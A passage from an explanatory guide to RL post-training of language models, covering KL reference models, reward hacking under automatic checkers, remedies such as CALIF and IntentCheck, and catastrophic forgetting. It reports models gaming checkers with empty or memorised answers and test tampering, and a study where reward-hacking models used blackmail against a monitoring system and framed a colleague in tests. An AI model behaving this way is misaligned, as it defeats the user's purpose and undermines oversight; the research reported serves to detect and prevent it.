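Training can also use several frozen reference models at once. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives exact solutions for this case, with either forward or reverse KL penalties. This could suit a developer who wants to stay close to one model's refusals and another's writing style, though both models would have to run on every response.

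### Resetting the reference model

Some recipes replace the reference model during training. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) does this because a fixed reference can eventually halt progress. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps, when the policy's accumulated divergence from the reference dominates the objective. ProRL periodically freezes a recent copy of the policy as the new reference and clears the optimiser's record of past gradients.

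*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes when its developers made such a reset. When they simply continued one run, its validation score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, the scores stopped improving and the divergence suddenly rose. Resetting both the reference model and the optimiser restored stability and allowed further improvement. Because the developers reset both together, these results do not show how much each reset contributed.

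The closed-form optimum shows that repeatedly resetting the reference model is a gradual way of reducing the penalty weight β. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to the optimum at β = 1, freezes the result as the new reference and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of a pass by $e$, so the pass rate rises from 20% to 40% after one round, 65% after two and over 99.9% after ten. A single round at β = 1, 0.5 or 0.1 would give the same pass rates, because $n$ rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/n$.

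Resetting the reference also means that the training log records divergence from the latest reference instead of the original aligned model. By the tenth round this divergence is almost zero, although the policy is 1.61 nats from the original model. Unintended changes also become part of the new baseline. If refusals of dangerous requests have slipped from 99% to 97% before a reset, the penalty then holds them at 97%. A developer who resets the reference should keep a copy of the original aligned model and continue to measure the divergence from it.

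*EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the fixed reference copy with a moving average of the policy, so the reference changes continuously. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly, but because the reference follows the policy, it protects the original alignment less than a fixed copy would.

### Removing it

Other training methods have no reference model. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) gives the example of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that removes the KL constraint. This saves the memory needed for a second model and the time needed to run that model on every response. It also removes a limit on how far the trained model can improve. That suits training in mathematical reasoning, where the developer wants the model to work in ways its starting version rarely did and cares mostly about a correct final answer.

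Methods without the penalty need another way to keep training stable. The survey of post-training lists clipping and dynamic sampling among the techniques they use. Clipping limits the size of each training step but not how far the model moves over thousands of steps.

The evidence on performance is mixed. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a smaller β gave higher scores on the trained task, and they note that regular resets can close the gap between penalised and unpenalised training. Zhang and colleagues' method, which keeps a penalty and updates its reference periodically, beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025. The method also used a new clipping rule, however, so the penalty may not explain the improvement.

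The argument for removing the reference model is weaker for the word limit than for mathematics, because without its penalty nothing in the objective favours a useful short answer over the canned sentence. Removing it would be safer if the scorer also graded completeness and refusals. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO usually gave a similar balance between new skill and lost abilities with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained on IFEval's instructions, which include word limits.

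## Does passing the check mean the behaviour was adopted?

Training against an automatic check usually raises the pass rate, but a response can pass without giving the user what they asked for. A model is reward hacking when it raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a coding agent might tamper with its tests, or an assistant might meet a word limit by leaving out the answer.

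### What the checker leaves out

IFBench's prompts combine a request, such as explaining what a piece of code does, with one or more constraints, such as not repeating any word more than five times. The benchmark's programs check only the constraints. Yoon and colleagues therefore also had language models rate how well each response answers the request, from 1 to 10, based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

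They applied both measures to frontier models and averaged the ratings of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given one of the requests without a constraint, it wrote a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the researchers required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated it 2.00, but IFBench counts it as a complete success.

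All the models in this comparison answered the plain requests well but did worse once the prompt included constraints. Some loss is unavoidable because an awkward constraint leaves less room for a good answer. But the models that met the most constraints generally lost the most quality, so a ranking based on constraints alone can favour models that neglect the request. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares AI models, measures instruction following only with IFBench's constraint score.

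### What happens to the answers during training

Comparing different companies' models can't show whether training on a checker caused the poor answers. OLMo 3, a family of open models, provides better evidence because its developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three models trained with DPO to the same models after further training with verifiable rewards. After the further training, all three met more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also included other tasks, so the checkable instructions may not be the only cause.

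Yoon and colleagues isolated that cause by repeating the IF-RLVR recipe on Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, in five settings. The average share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. But the quality of their answers, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in every setting, and the average score dropped from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function under the rule about repeated words. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the function in three sentences. That answer passed the check, and the judge gave it a 7. After training, the model answered with only the word "config", which also passed the check, but the judge gave it a 1.

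In this example, the untrained model had already met the constraint, so training had nothing to fix. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts that the models passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 points on prompts that they passed only after training. Meeting a difficult constraint may account for part of the larger loss, but it can't explain the drop on prompts where the models already complied.

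Constraints on individual words were the hardest for the untrained models. Training raised compliance most on these constraints, but it also lowered quality most and made responses much shorter. Across all of IFBench, the average response from Qwen3-1.7B shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed signs of this when they introduced the method. As Tülu 3 8B improved on both tests of constraint-following, its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They called this over-optimisation and suggested adding a reward based on human preferences. They also noted that a request and a constraint can conflict, as when a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models prioritise the request, whereas models trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritise the constraint.

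For the 100-word assistant, these results mean that part of a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 90% could come from answers that have become useless. The developer would need to rate the passing answers before and after training, and to write the judge's instructions carefully. Yoon and colleagues' judge rewards thorough coverage, so it would probably mark down a good answer for being short.

### Raising the KL coefficient

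Yoon and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in their main runs. At that value, the penalty barely reduces the reward for a canned reply. The obvious remedy is a larger coefficient. They tried seven values from 0 to 0.05 on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. Before training, this model met the constraints of 22.22% of IFBench prompts and had a quality rating of 3.98.

Larger values of β protected quality. At β = 0.001, the model met the constraints of 41.44% of the prompts, with a quality of 2.16. At β = 0.05, quality was back at 3.98, but only because the penalty had prevented almost all of the learning. The model met the constraints of 23.00% of the prompts, less than one percentage point more than before training.

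This finding describes how training went in practice. In theory, 0.05 is a weak penalty, and the optimal policy would almost always pass a prompt that the reference model passes 22% of the time. The test was also harder than the training task, because IFBench uses constraints the model had not been trained on. Even so, a developer who relied on β alone would have faced the same poor choice.

One reason is that the penalty applies to both useful and harmful changes. It compares the policy with the reference model's behaviour on the full prompt, including the constraint, and Qwen3-1.7B usually broke the constraint. It therefore penalises a move towards compliance as well as a move towards an empty reply.

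### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), uses the frozen reference model to judge whether a response still looks like an answer to the request. It starts from Bayes' rule. With $x$ for the request, $c$ for the constraint and $y$ for the response,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the factor left out is the same for every response. The best response is therefore the one that maximises

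$$\ln p(c\mid x,y)+\ln p(y\mid x)$$

The first term depends on whether the response meets the constraint, which the checker measures. The second depends on how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. IF-RLVR's reward leaves out this second term. The answer "config" scores perfectly on the first term and very low on the second.

The reference model can estimate the missing term. It reads the response with only the request in its prompt, and the program averages the log-probabilities of the tokens:

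$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\right)$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, this average was −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%. After training with the checker alone, it was −5.91, or about 0.3%.

#### Why a simple bonus fails

Yoon and colleagues tried rewarding passing responses for a high $\ell$ by adding a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$, but the answers became even worse than with the checker alone. The average log-probability rose to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

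The bonus had become another score that the model could hack, so CALIF rewards a response only if its likelihood is high enough but not suspiciously high.

#### How the reward works

For the 100-word assistant, the request is the user's question and the constraint is an instruction to answer in at most 100 words. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model. It writes $y_0$ with the question and the instruction in its prompt, and $y_1$ with the question alone.
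2. Compute the average log-probability of each response with only the question in the prompt. This gives a lower bound, $\ell_0$, and an upper bound, $\ell_1$.
3. During training, compute $\ell$ in the same way for every response that the policy samples.
4. Combine it with the checker's score, $r_{\text{ver}}$, which is the share of constraints that the response meets.

The reward has three cases:

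$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if }\ell<\ell_0\\[2pt] r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha & \text{if }\ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\text{ and }r_{\text{ver}}>0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }\ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

A response within the bounds that meets none of the constraints also gets 0. The bonus α was 0.1 in the main experiments. Occasionally $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, in which case there is no band and no bonus, but the reward is still 0 above $\ell_1$.

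The lower bound reflects how well the model answered under the constraint before training, so a response below it may have given up answer quality to meet the constraint. The upper bound comes from the model's natural answer to the question. The table shows invented values for a prompt with bounds of −1.4 and −0.6.

| Response | $\ell$ | Within 100 words? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer of 90 words | −1.0 | Yes | 1.1 |
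| Canned sentence unrelated to the question | −3.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| One phrase repeated ten times | −0.2 | Yes | 0 |
| Complete answer of 180 words | −0.7 | No | 0 |

The canned sentence scores only 0.1 less than the good answer, but this difference can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses to a prompt pass and four of them earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whereas the checker alone would produce no update. The bonus therefore has the most influence once the model has learned to pass. This normalization may be why CALIF worked with every α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

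#### Results

The averages over the five model settings show what the band preserves and what it costs:

| Training | Constraints met | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checker alone (IF-RLVR) | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only about 43% of the gain in compliance. Some of the difference consists of passes no developer would want, such as "config", but the averages don't show how much.

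On prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with the checker alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two methods' responses in both orders. It rated CALIF's response better in 1,065 cases and the checker-trained model's better in 222, with 213 ties.

Yoon and colleagues also ran three benchmarks that grade responses against written criteria, including some about content. CALIF improved on the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone did so in 14. The checker-trained models beat CALIF in only four comparisons, all on format, the category closest to the constraints used in training.

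Removing parts of the reward showed that it needs both bounds. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning:

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average $\ell$ | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
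| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the model went back to very short, unlikely replies. Removing the upper bound made its responses longer and more predictable, though less so than the simple bonus had.

Each bound is set by a single sampled response, so chance could shift the band. The researchers also estimated each bound from eight samples and tried both a narrower and a wider band, but the results hardly changed. CALIF also preserved most of the quality with β set to 0, so the band can be effective without a KL penalty. CALIF still needs the reference model, which must process each sampled response once to compute $\ell$.

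With quality at about 4.0 in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B met the constraints of 28.78% of the prompts after CALIF, but only 23.00% after training with a larger β (0.05).

The evidence has limits. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might answer better under the checker alone or get around the band in a new way. Language models supplied all the quality ratings, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied nearly all of those in the training experiments. The standard to preserve was also low, an average of 4.59 out of 10.

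CALIF also depends on the reference model already answering the plain request well, which may be a problem for the 100-word assistant. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "The capital of France is Paris", in which almost every token is predictable. If $y_1$ was a longer, less predictable paragraph, the short answer would exceed the upper bound and get a reward of 0, even though it is exactly what the developer wants. Before training with the band, the developer should check how often good short answers fall outside it.

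### Asking a model about intent

A language model can also judge directly whether a response does what the user wanted. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds this judgement into the reward with a step called IntentCheck. The grading model identifies the purpose of the instruction and returns 1 if the response fulfils it and 0 if not. The reward is 1 only if the response passes both IntentCheck and all the ordinary checks.

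To test whether this reduced hacking, they wrote trap instructions that each invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives a placeholder as an example of the format. A model that returns the placeholder instead of writing a title has taken the shortcut. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the response matches at least one known pattern. They left the traps out of the reward because a model trained on them could learn to avoid those patterns and continue with others.

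Without IntentCheck, a model could score 90.0% on IFEval and still have a high hack rate, so a high score did not rule out hacking. When Guo and colleagues trained with programs alone, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 72.64% to 83.73%.

Without IntentCheck, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 did not stop the hacking. Adding the penalty to IntentCheck lowered the IFEval score by about a point. Yoon and colleagues' results also suggest that a coefficient small enough to allow learning doesn't protect the answers.

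Running trap instructions throughout training takes little compute, but they detect only the shortcuts someone anticipated. Guo and colleagues looked for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The answer "config" would not match any of these patterns.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with rewards from a judge model, which give the same bonus of 0.1 to a response that meets at least one constraint and scores above the judge's average. The judge was either the model itself before training or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

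| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints met | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF's band | 29.78% | 5.23 | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| Model as its own judge | 28.11% | 4.64 | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 | 41.00% | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge produced somewhat better answers and slightly lower compliance. Its advantage in quality may be overstated, because the judges in training used the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation. On the three benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF did better than both judges in most comparisons. It also takes less work and computation, since nobody has to write grading criteria or run a second large model. But a judge can apply criteria that the reference model's probabilities don't capture, such as whether a short answer about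 a medicine includes the maximum dose.

### Faulty checkers and tainted examples

In some tasks the checker is flawed, and correcting it can remove the incentive to cheat. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule gives the right labels for those same trains, so a model can pass by listing each train's label without finding a rule.

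Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming all the trains and cars and testing the same output again, because a real rule still works after the change but a list of names does not. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming test. In the first run, the scores on both tests rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

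This experiment is stronger evidence than the survey of existing models, because those models differ in many ways besides their training rewards. The survey found no shortcuts in models without RLVR, but the number of shortcuts varied widely among models with it. Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took a shortcut on 4 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on 368. OLMo 3 32B took none, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13. GPT-5 mini went from none at its lowest reasoning effort to more than 80 at its highest. A test run after little training, or with little reasoning, could therefore miss a shortcut that would appear with more of either.

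Models can also learn hacking from the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built an arithmetic task that a model could pass by either solving the problem or interfering with the test. They used the test result for training and a separate, exact check of the answer for evaluation. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

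The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and first trained them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had all passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models now learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming tests.

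Filtered self-training and demonstrations from a larger model carry the same risk, because both keep any response that the scorer accepts. Developers should delete empty answers from the accepted examples, even if they find only a few among thousands. Khalifa and colleagues found that a higher proportion of cheating examples led models to begin hacking sooner, with the total fixed at 2,000 examples.

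Developers can look for faults before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means running it on many unusual inputs to find wrong responses that it accepts. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches training environments for weaknesses. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer find a successful exploit. These methods suit coding tasks, in which a loophole is usually a defect that someone can repair, but the word counter would still check only length after any repair.

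### When reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its training task may also behave worse elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to replicate an experiment on this by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the system prompt hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. By the end of training, models that learned to exploit these loopholes did so almost every time.

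The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also tried to get the models to deceive and to cooperate with harmful requests. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs that never learned to.

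Two changes reduced the effect. One was fixing the loopholes, which removed the opportunity to hack. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that hacking is acceptable in this case. Models trained with it still hacked, but they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting may therefore protect a model's wider alignment, but it doesn't make the model adopt the target behaviour.

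Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking when questioned, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than without the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated values are evidently a poor guide to how further training will affect it.

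These results all come from one model and one set of tasks, in which the prompt pointed out the loopholes. They don't show that an assistant would become more dangerous by learning to give empty answers under a word limit. The value of inoculation prompting is also uncertain. In another replication, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found the highest average misalignment with a prompt that asked the model to hack. They cautioned that misalignment was rare on most of their tests and the margins of error were wide, so their results are weak evidence about whether such prompts work.

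## How much general capability is lost?

In published experiments, training a model on a new task has lowered its average score on unrelated tests by between 0 and almost 40 points. Reinforcement learning usually lowers the score by a few points at most. The largest losses come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text that another model wrote, but researchers disagree about whether the text or the training settings cause them. A lower learning rate may be enough if the cause is the settings, but if it is the text, the developer has to generate new responses throughout training.

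Researchers call the loss of general capability catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after training, typically IFEval, MMLU for general knowledge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and HumanEval for code. Below, the gain is the rise in the new task's score, and the drop is the fall in the average score on the other benchmarks.

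### Drift from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect both the gain on the new task and the drop in general capability, they trained dozens of models and compared the Pareto frontiers of the two methods. A model is on the frontier if no other model trained by the same method beats it on the new task without forgetting more.

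GRPO improved performance on the new task while hardly changing scores on earlier abilities. SFT lowered those scores, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough to train to completion many times. A small network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so 2 was a correct answer for an image of a 4. As in language tasks, many different ways of answering were fully correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers used this as the ability it might forget.

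The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's inputs, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. A quadratic curve through the results accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and models trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The usual KL penalty puts the two models in the opposite order, and that version predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93). Measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

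The researchers then tested whether SFT could avoid forgetting if its training answers were close to the original model's. For the digit task, they could calculate the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between gains on the new task and loss of general capability. In both tests, the outputs the network learned to produce affected the result more than the training algorithm did.

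Two policies for the 100-word assistant can comply equally well but drift by different amounts. Suppose 15% of the reference model's responses are short paragraphs, 5% are short lists and 80% are long. One policy keeps the original three-to-one ratio of short paragraphs to short lists. The other has learned from a teacher that nearly always writes lists.

| Policy | Short paragraphs | Short lists | Long answers | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$ |
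|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original mix | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 1.54 nats | 3.19 nats |
| Copies the teacher | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.85 nats | 3.76 nats |

Both pass 99% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning converges to the fully passing policy nearest its starting point, which is the one that keeps the original mix. SFT instead fits the policy to its training text, whether or not that text keeps the original mix.

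The last column also shows why their predictor is hard to apply to a change of manner. In both rows, 3.51 nats come from the near-disappearance of long answers, which the developer wants, so a large value does not show that anything went wrong. In this example, the usual order separates the two policies more clearly.

### Who wrote the training text

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own current responses and learns from failures. These differences might explain the result. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods.

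| Method | Trains on current responses? | Learns from failures? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

The amount of forgetting varied with the source of the responses. Removing failed responses from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, and adding them to offline training did not reduce it.

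Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more models (two Llama and two Qwen, with 1 to 8 billion parameters). They trained each model on IFEval-style instructions, MMLU or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then tested it on the tasks it had not trained on, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Their average drop therefore mixes general capability with refusal behaviour. The table gives the drop in points for the larger models, where a negative number is an improvement.

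| Model | New task | SFT on a 70B model's responses | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 14.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 29.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

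Reinforcement learning reduced general capability by more than a point only when the new task was following instructions about length, format and wording, which is also the task most similar to keeping to a 100-word limit.

The KL penalty explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues removed it by lowering β from 0.05 to 0, the balance between the gain in the target behaviour and the drop in general capability hardly changed, except in Llama models trained on IFEval's instructions. Training a model to follow a word limit is similar to that exception, so a developer doing this has reason to keep the penalty.

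These models still learned with a coefficient of 0.05, but the same coefficient blocked almost all learning in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, which tested a smaller model on constraints it had not been trained on.

#### How fresh the responses must be

Generating new responses at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also tried generating them less often. Filtered self-training still caused severe forgetting when all the responses were sampled once from the starting model. When the team instead sampled and filtered new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts, two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting.

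For the 100-word assistant, this means sampling again from the updated model after each pass through the 1,000 prompts. In Chaudhry's experiment with number puzzles, such rounds also improved accuracy on the new task, so the extra sampling can be worthwhile both for preserving general capability and for learning the new behaviour.

The failure of the single round is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, filtered self-training has the same target as reinforcement learning, the nearest passing policy, so it should forget just as little. Chen and colleagues estimated divergence for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the direction that *RL's Razor* favours, and their measurements show that it does not explain the discrepancy.

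| Method | IFEval: drop | IFEval: KL | MMLU: drop | MMLU: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-training, one round | 3.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| SFT on a 70B model's responses | 6.2 | 47.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop on both tasks. On MMLU, however, filtered self-training had a third of SFT's divergence but a slightly larger drop. Across all the methods and tasks measured this way, the correlation between divergence and drop was 0.52, so divergence explains about 27% of the variation in the drop. Pooling different tasks probably lowers that figure, and each estimate comes from only 100 examples. Divergence is a useful warning sign, but a small value doesn't guarantee that the model's abilities are intact.

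Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. Fitting samples from the target, as SFT does, pulled probability away from the old curve. Training on the model's own samples moved the new curve into place and barely changed the old one. However, a model that started with only one curve forgot slightly more when trained on its own samples than with SFT. On-policy training also caused forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence that on-policy training limits forgetting when the aligned model almost never shows the target behaviour.

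### The learning rate

Joshi and colleagues dispute that SFT causes forgetting because of where its training text comes from. They argue that earlier comparisons used overly aggressive settings for SFT. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the model's weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each change. With a fixed number of passes over the data, a smaller batch means more changes.

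They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on the same set of about 4,000 tool-use demonstrations, making two passes over the data each time. One run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, for roughly 126 updates. The other used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, for about 500 updates. The run with the lower learning rate scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, but retained 9.27 points more on the average of the six benchmarks.

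Most of the damage in the aggressive run was to tasks where the model had to write something. Its IFEval score fell from 73.3 to 40.1 and its HumanEval score from 64.0 to 47.4. Its score on MMLU, which is multiple choice, fell by just over a point, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss nearly all of the damage. Across three tasks at the highest learning rate tested, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require written responses and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options.

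Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the learning rate and batch size for SFT. The table shows the gain on the new task and the change in the average across the other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
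| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The text still came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so its source cannot explain the difference between the first two columns. Gentle SFT matched or nearly matched GRPO for the 8-billion-parameter model, but GRPO retained more on both tasks for the small model. The comparison may favour SFT, because Joshi and colleagues tuned the SFT settings but ran GRPO with only one configuration per task.

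The two groups disagree about what a low learning rate can achieve. Chen and colleagues had tried one with filtered self-training and found that it reduced forgetting but never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes. That test used the model's own filtered responses and a larger batch, so it does not directly contradict the table. The original learning rate is also unclear. Chen and colleagues' paper gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for its 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but Joshi and colleagues took $5\times10^{-5}$ from the released training script. The lower rate, with a smaller batch, produced the mild loss of 1.6 points on IFEval.

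This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, because it compared frontiers across dozens of settings. Its result could still reflect the learning rate if none of the SFT runs used a low enough one. Together, the experiments suggest that on-policy training is a reliable way to avoid large losses, but not the only one.

### Two rules for choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually keep the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, with the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives that also count the losses. The first, joint utility, subtracts the average drop $D$ from the gain $G$ and picks the checkpoint with the highest result:

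$$U=G-D$$

The second sets a forgetting budget $\varepsilon$ and picks the checkpoint with the largest gain among those that stay within it:

$$\max G\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\le\varepsilon$$

The two tool-use runs make a simple test. The untrained model scored 41.2 on tool use and 65.0 on the other benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Tool use | Other benchmarks | Gain | Drop | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
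| Gentle SFT | 66.3 | 63.5 | 25.1 | 1.4 | 23.7 |
| Aggressive SFT | 67.4 | 54.3 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 15.4 |

The aggressive run scores highest on tool use, but the gentle run has the highest joint utility and is also the best choice if general capability may fall by at most 2 points. A developer would prefer the aggressive run only if they valued a point of tool use nine times as highly as a point on the other benchmarks.

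The rules can disagree when the new behaviour starts from a low base. Suppose the 100-word assistant starts with a pass rate of 20%. One checkpoint raises this to 80% and loses 1 point of general capability, while another raises it to 92% and loses 8. The gains are 60 and 72 points, so the joint utilities are 59 and 64. The second checkpoint has the higher joint utility, but only the first stays within a budget of 2 points. Joint utility weights the two scores equally, though a point of word-limit compliance is probably worth less than a point of general capability. With a budget, the developer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between the scores, but still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

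Either rule should calculate the gain from a measure of adoption, such as the share of answers that are both short and complete, rather than from the raw pass rate.

Testing every checkpoint on nine kinds of ability is expensive. Joshi and colleagues found that most of them rose and fell together, so a few could stand in for the rest. MMLU, a mathematics benchmark and a test of refusals led to the same choices as the full set on all three of their tasks, although they had used one of those tasks to pick the three tests. They also describe a shorter search:

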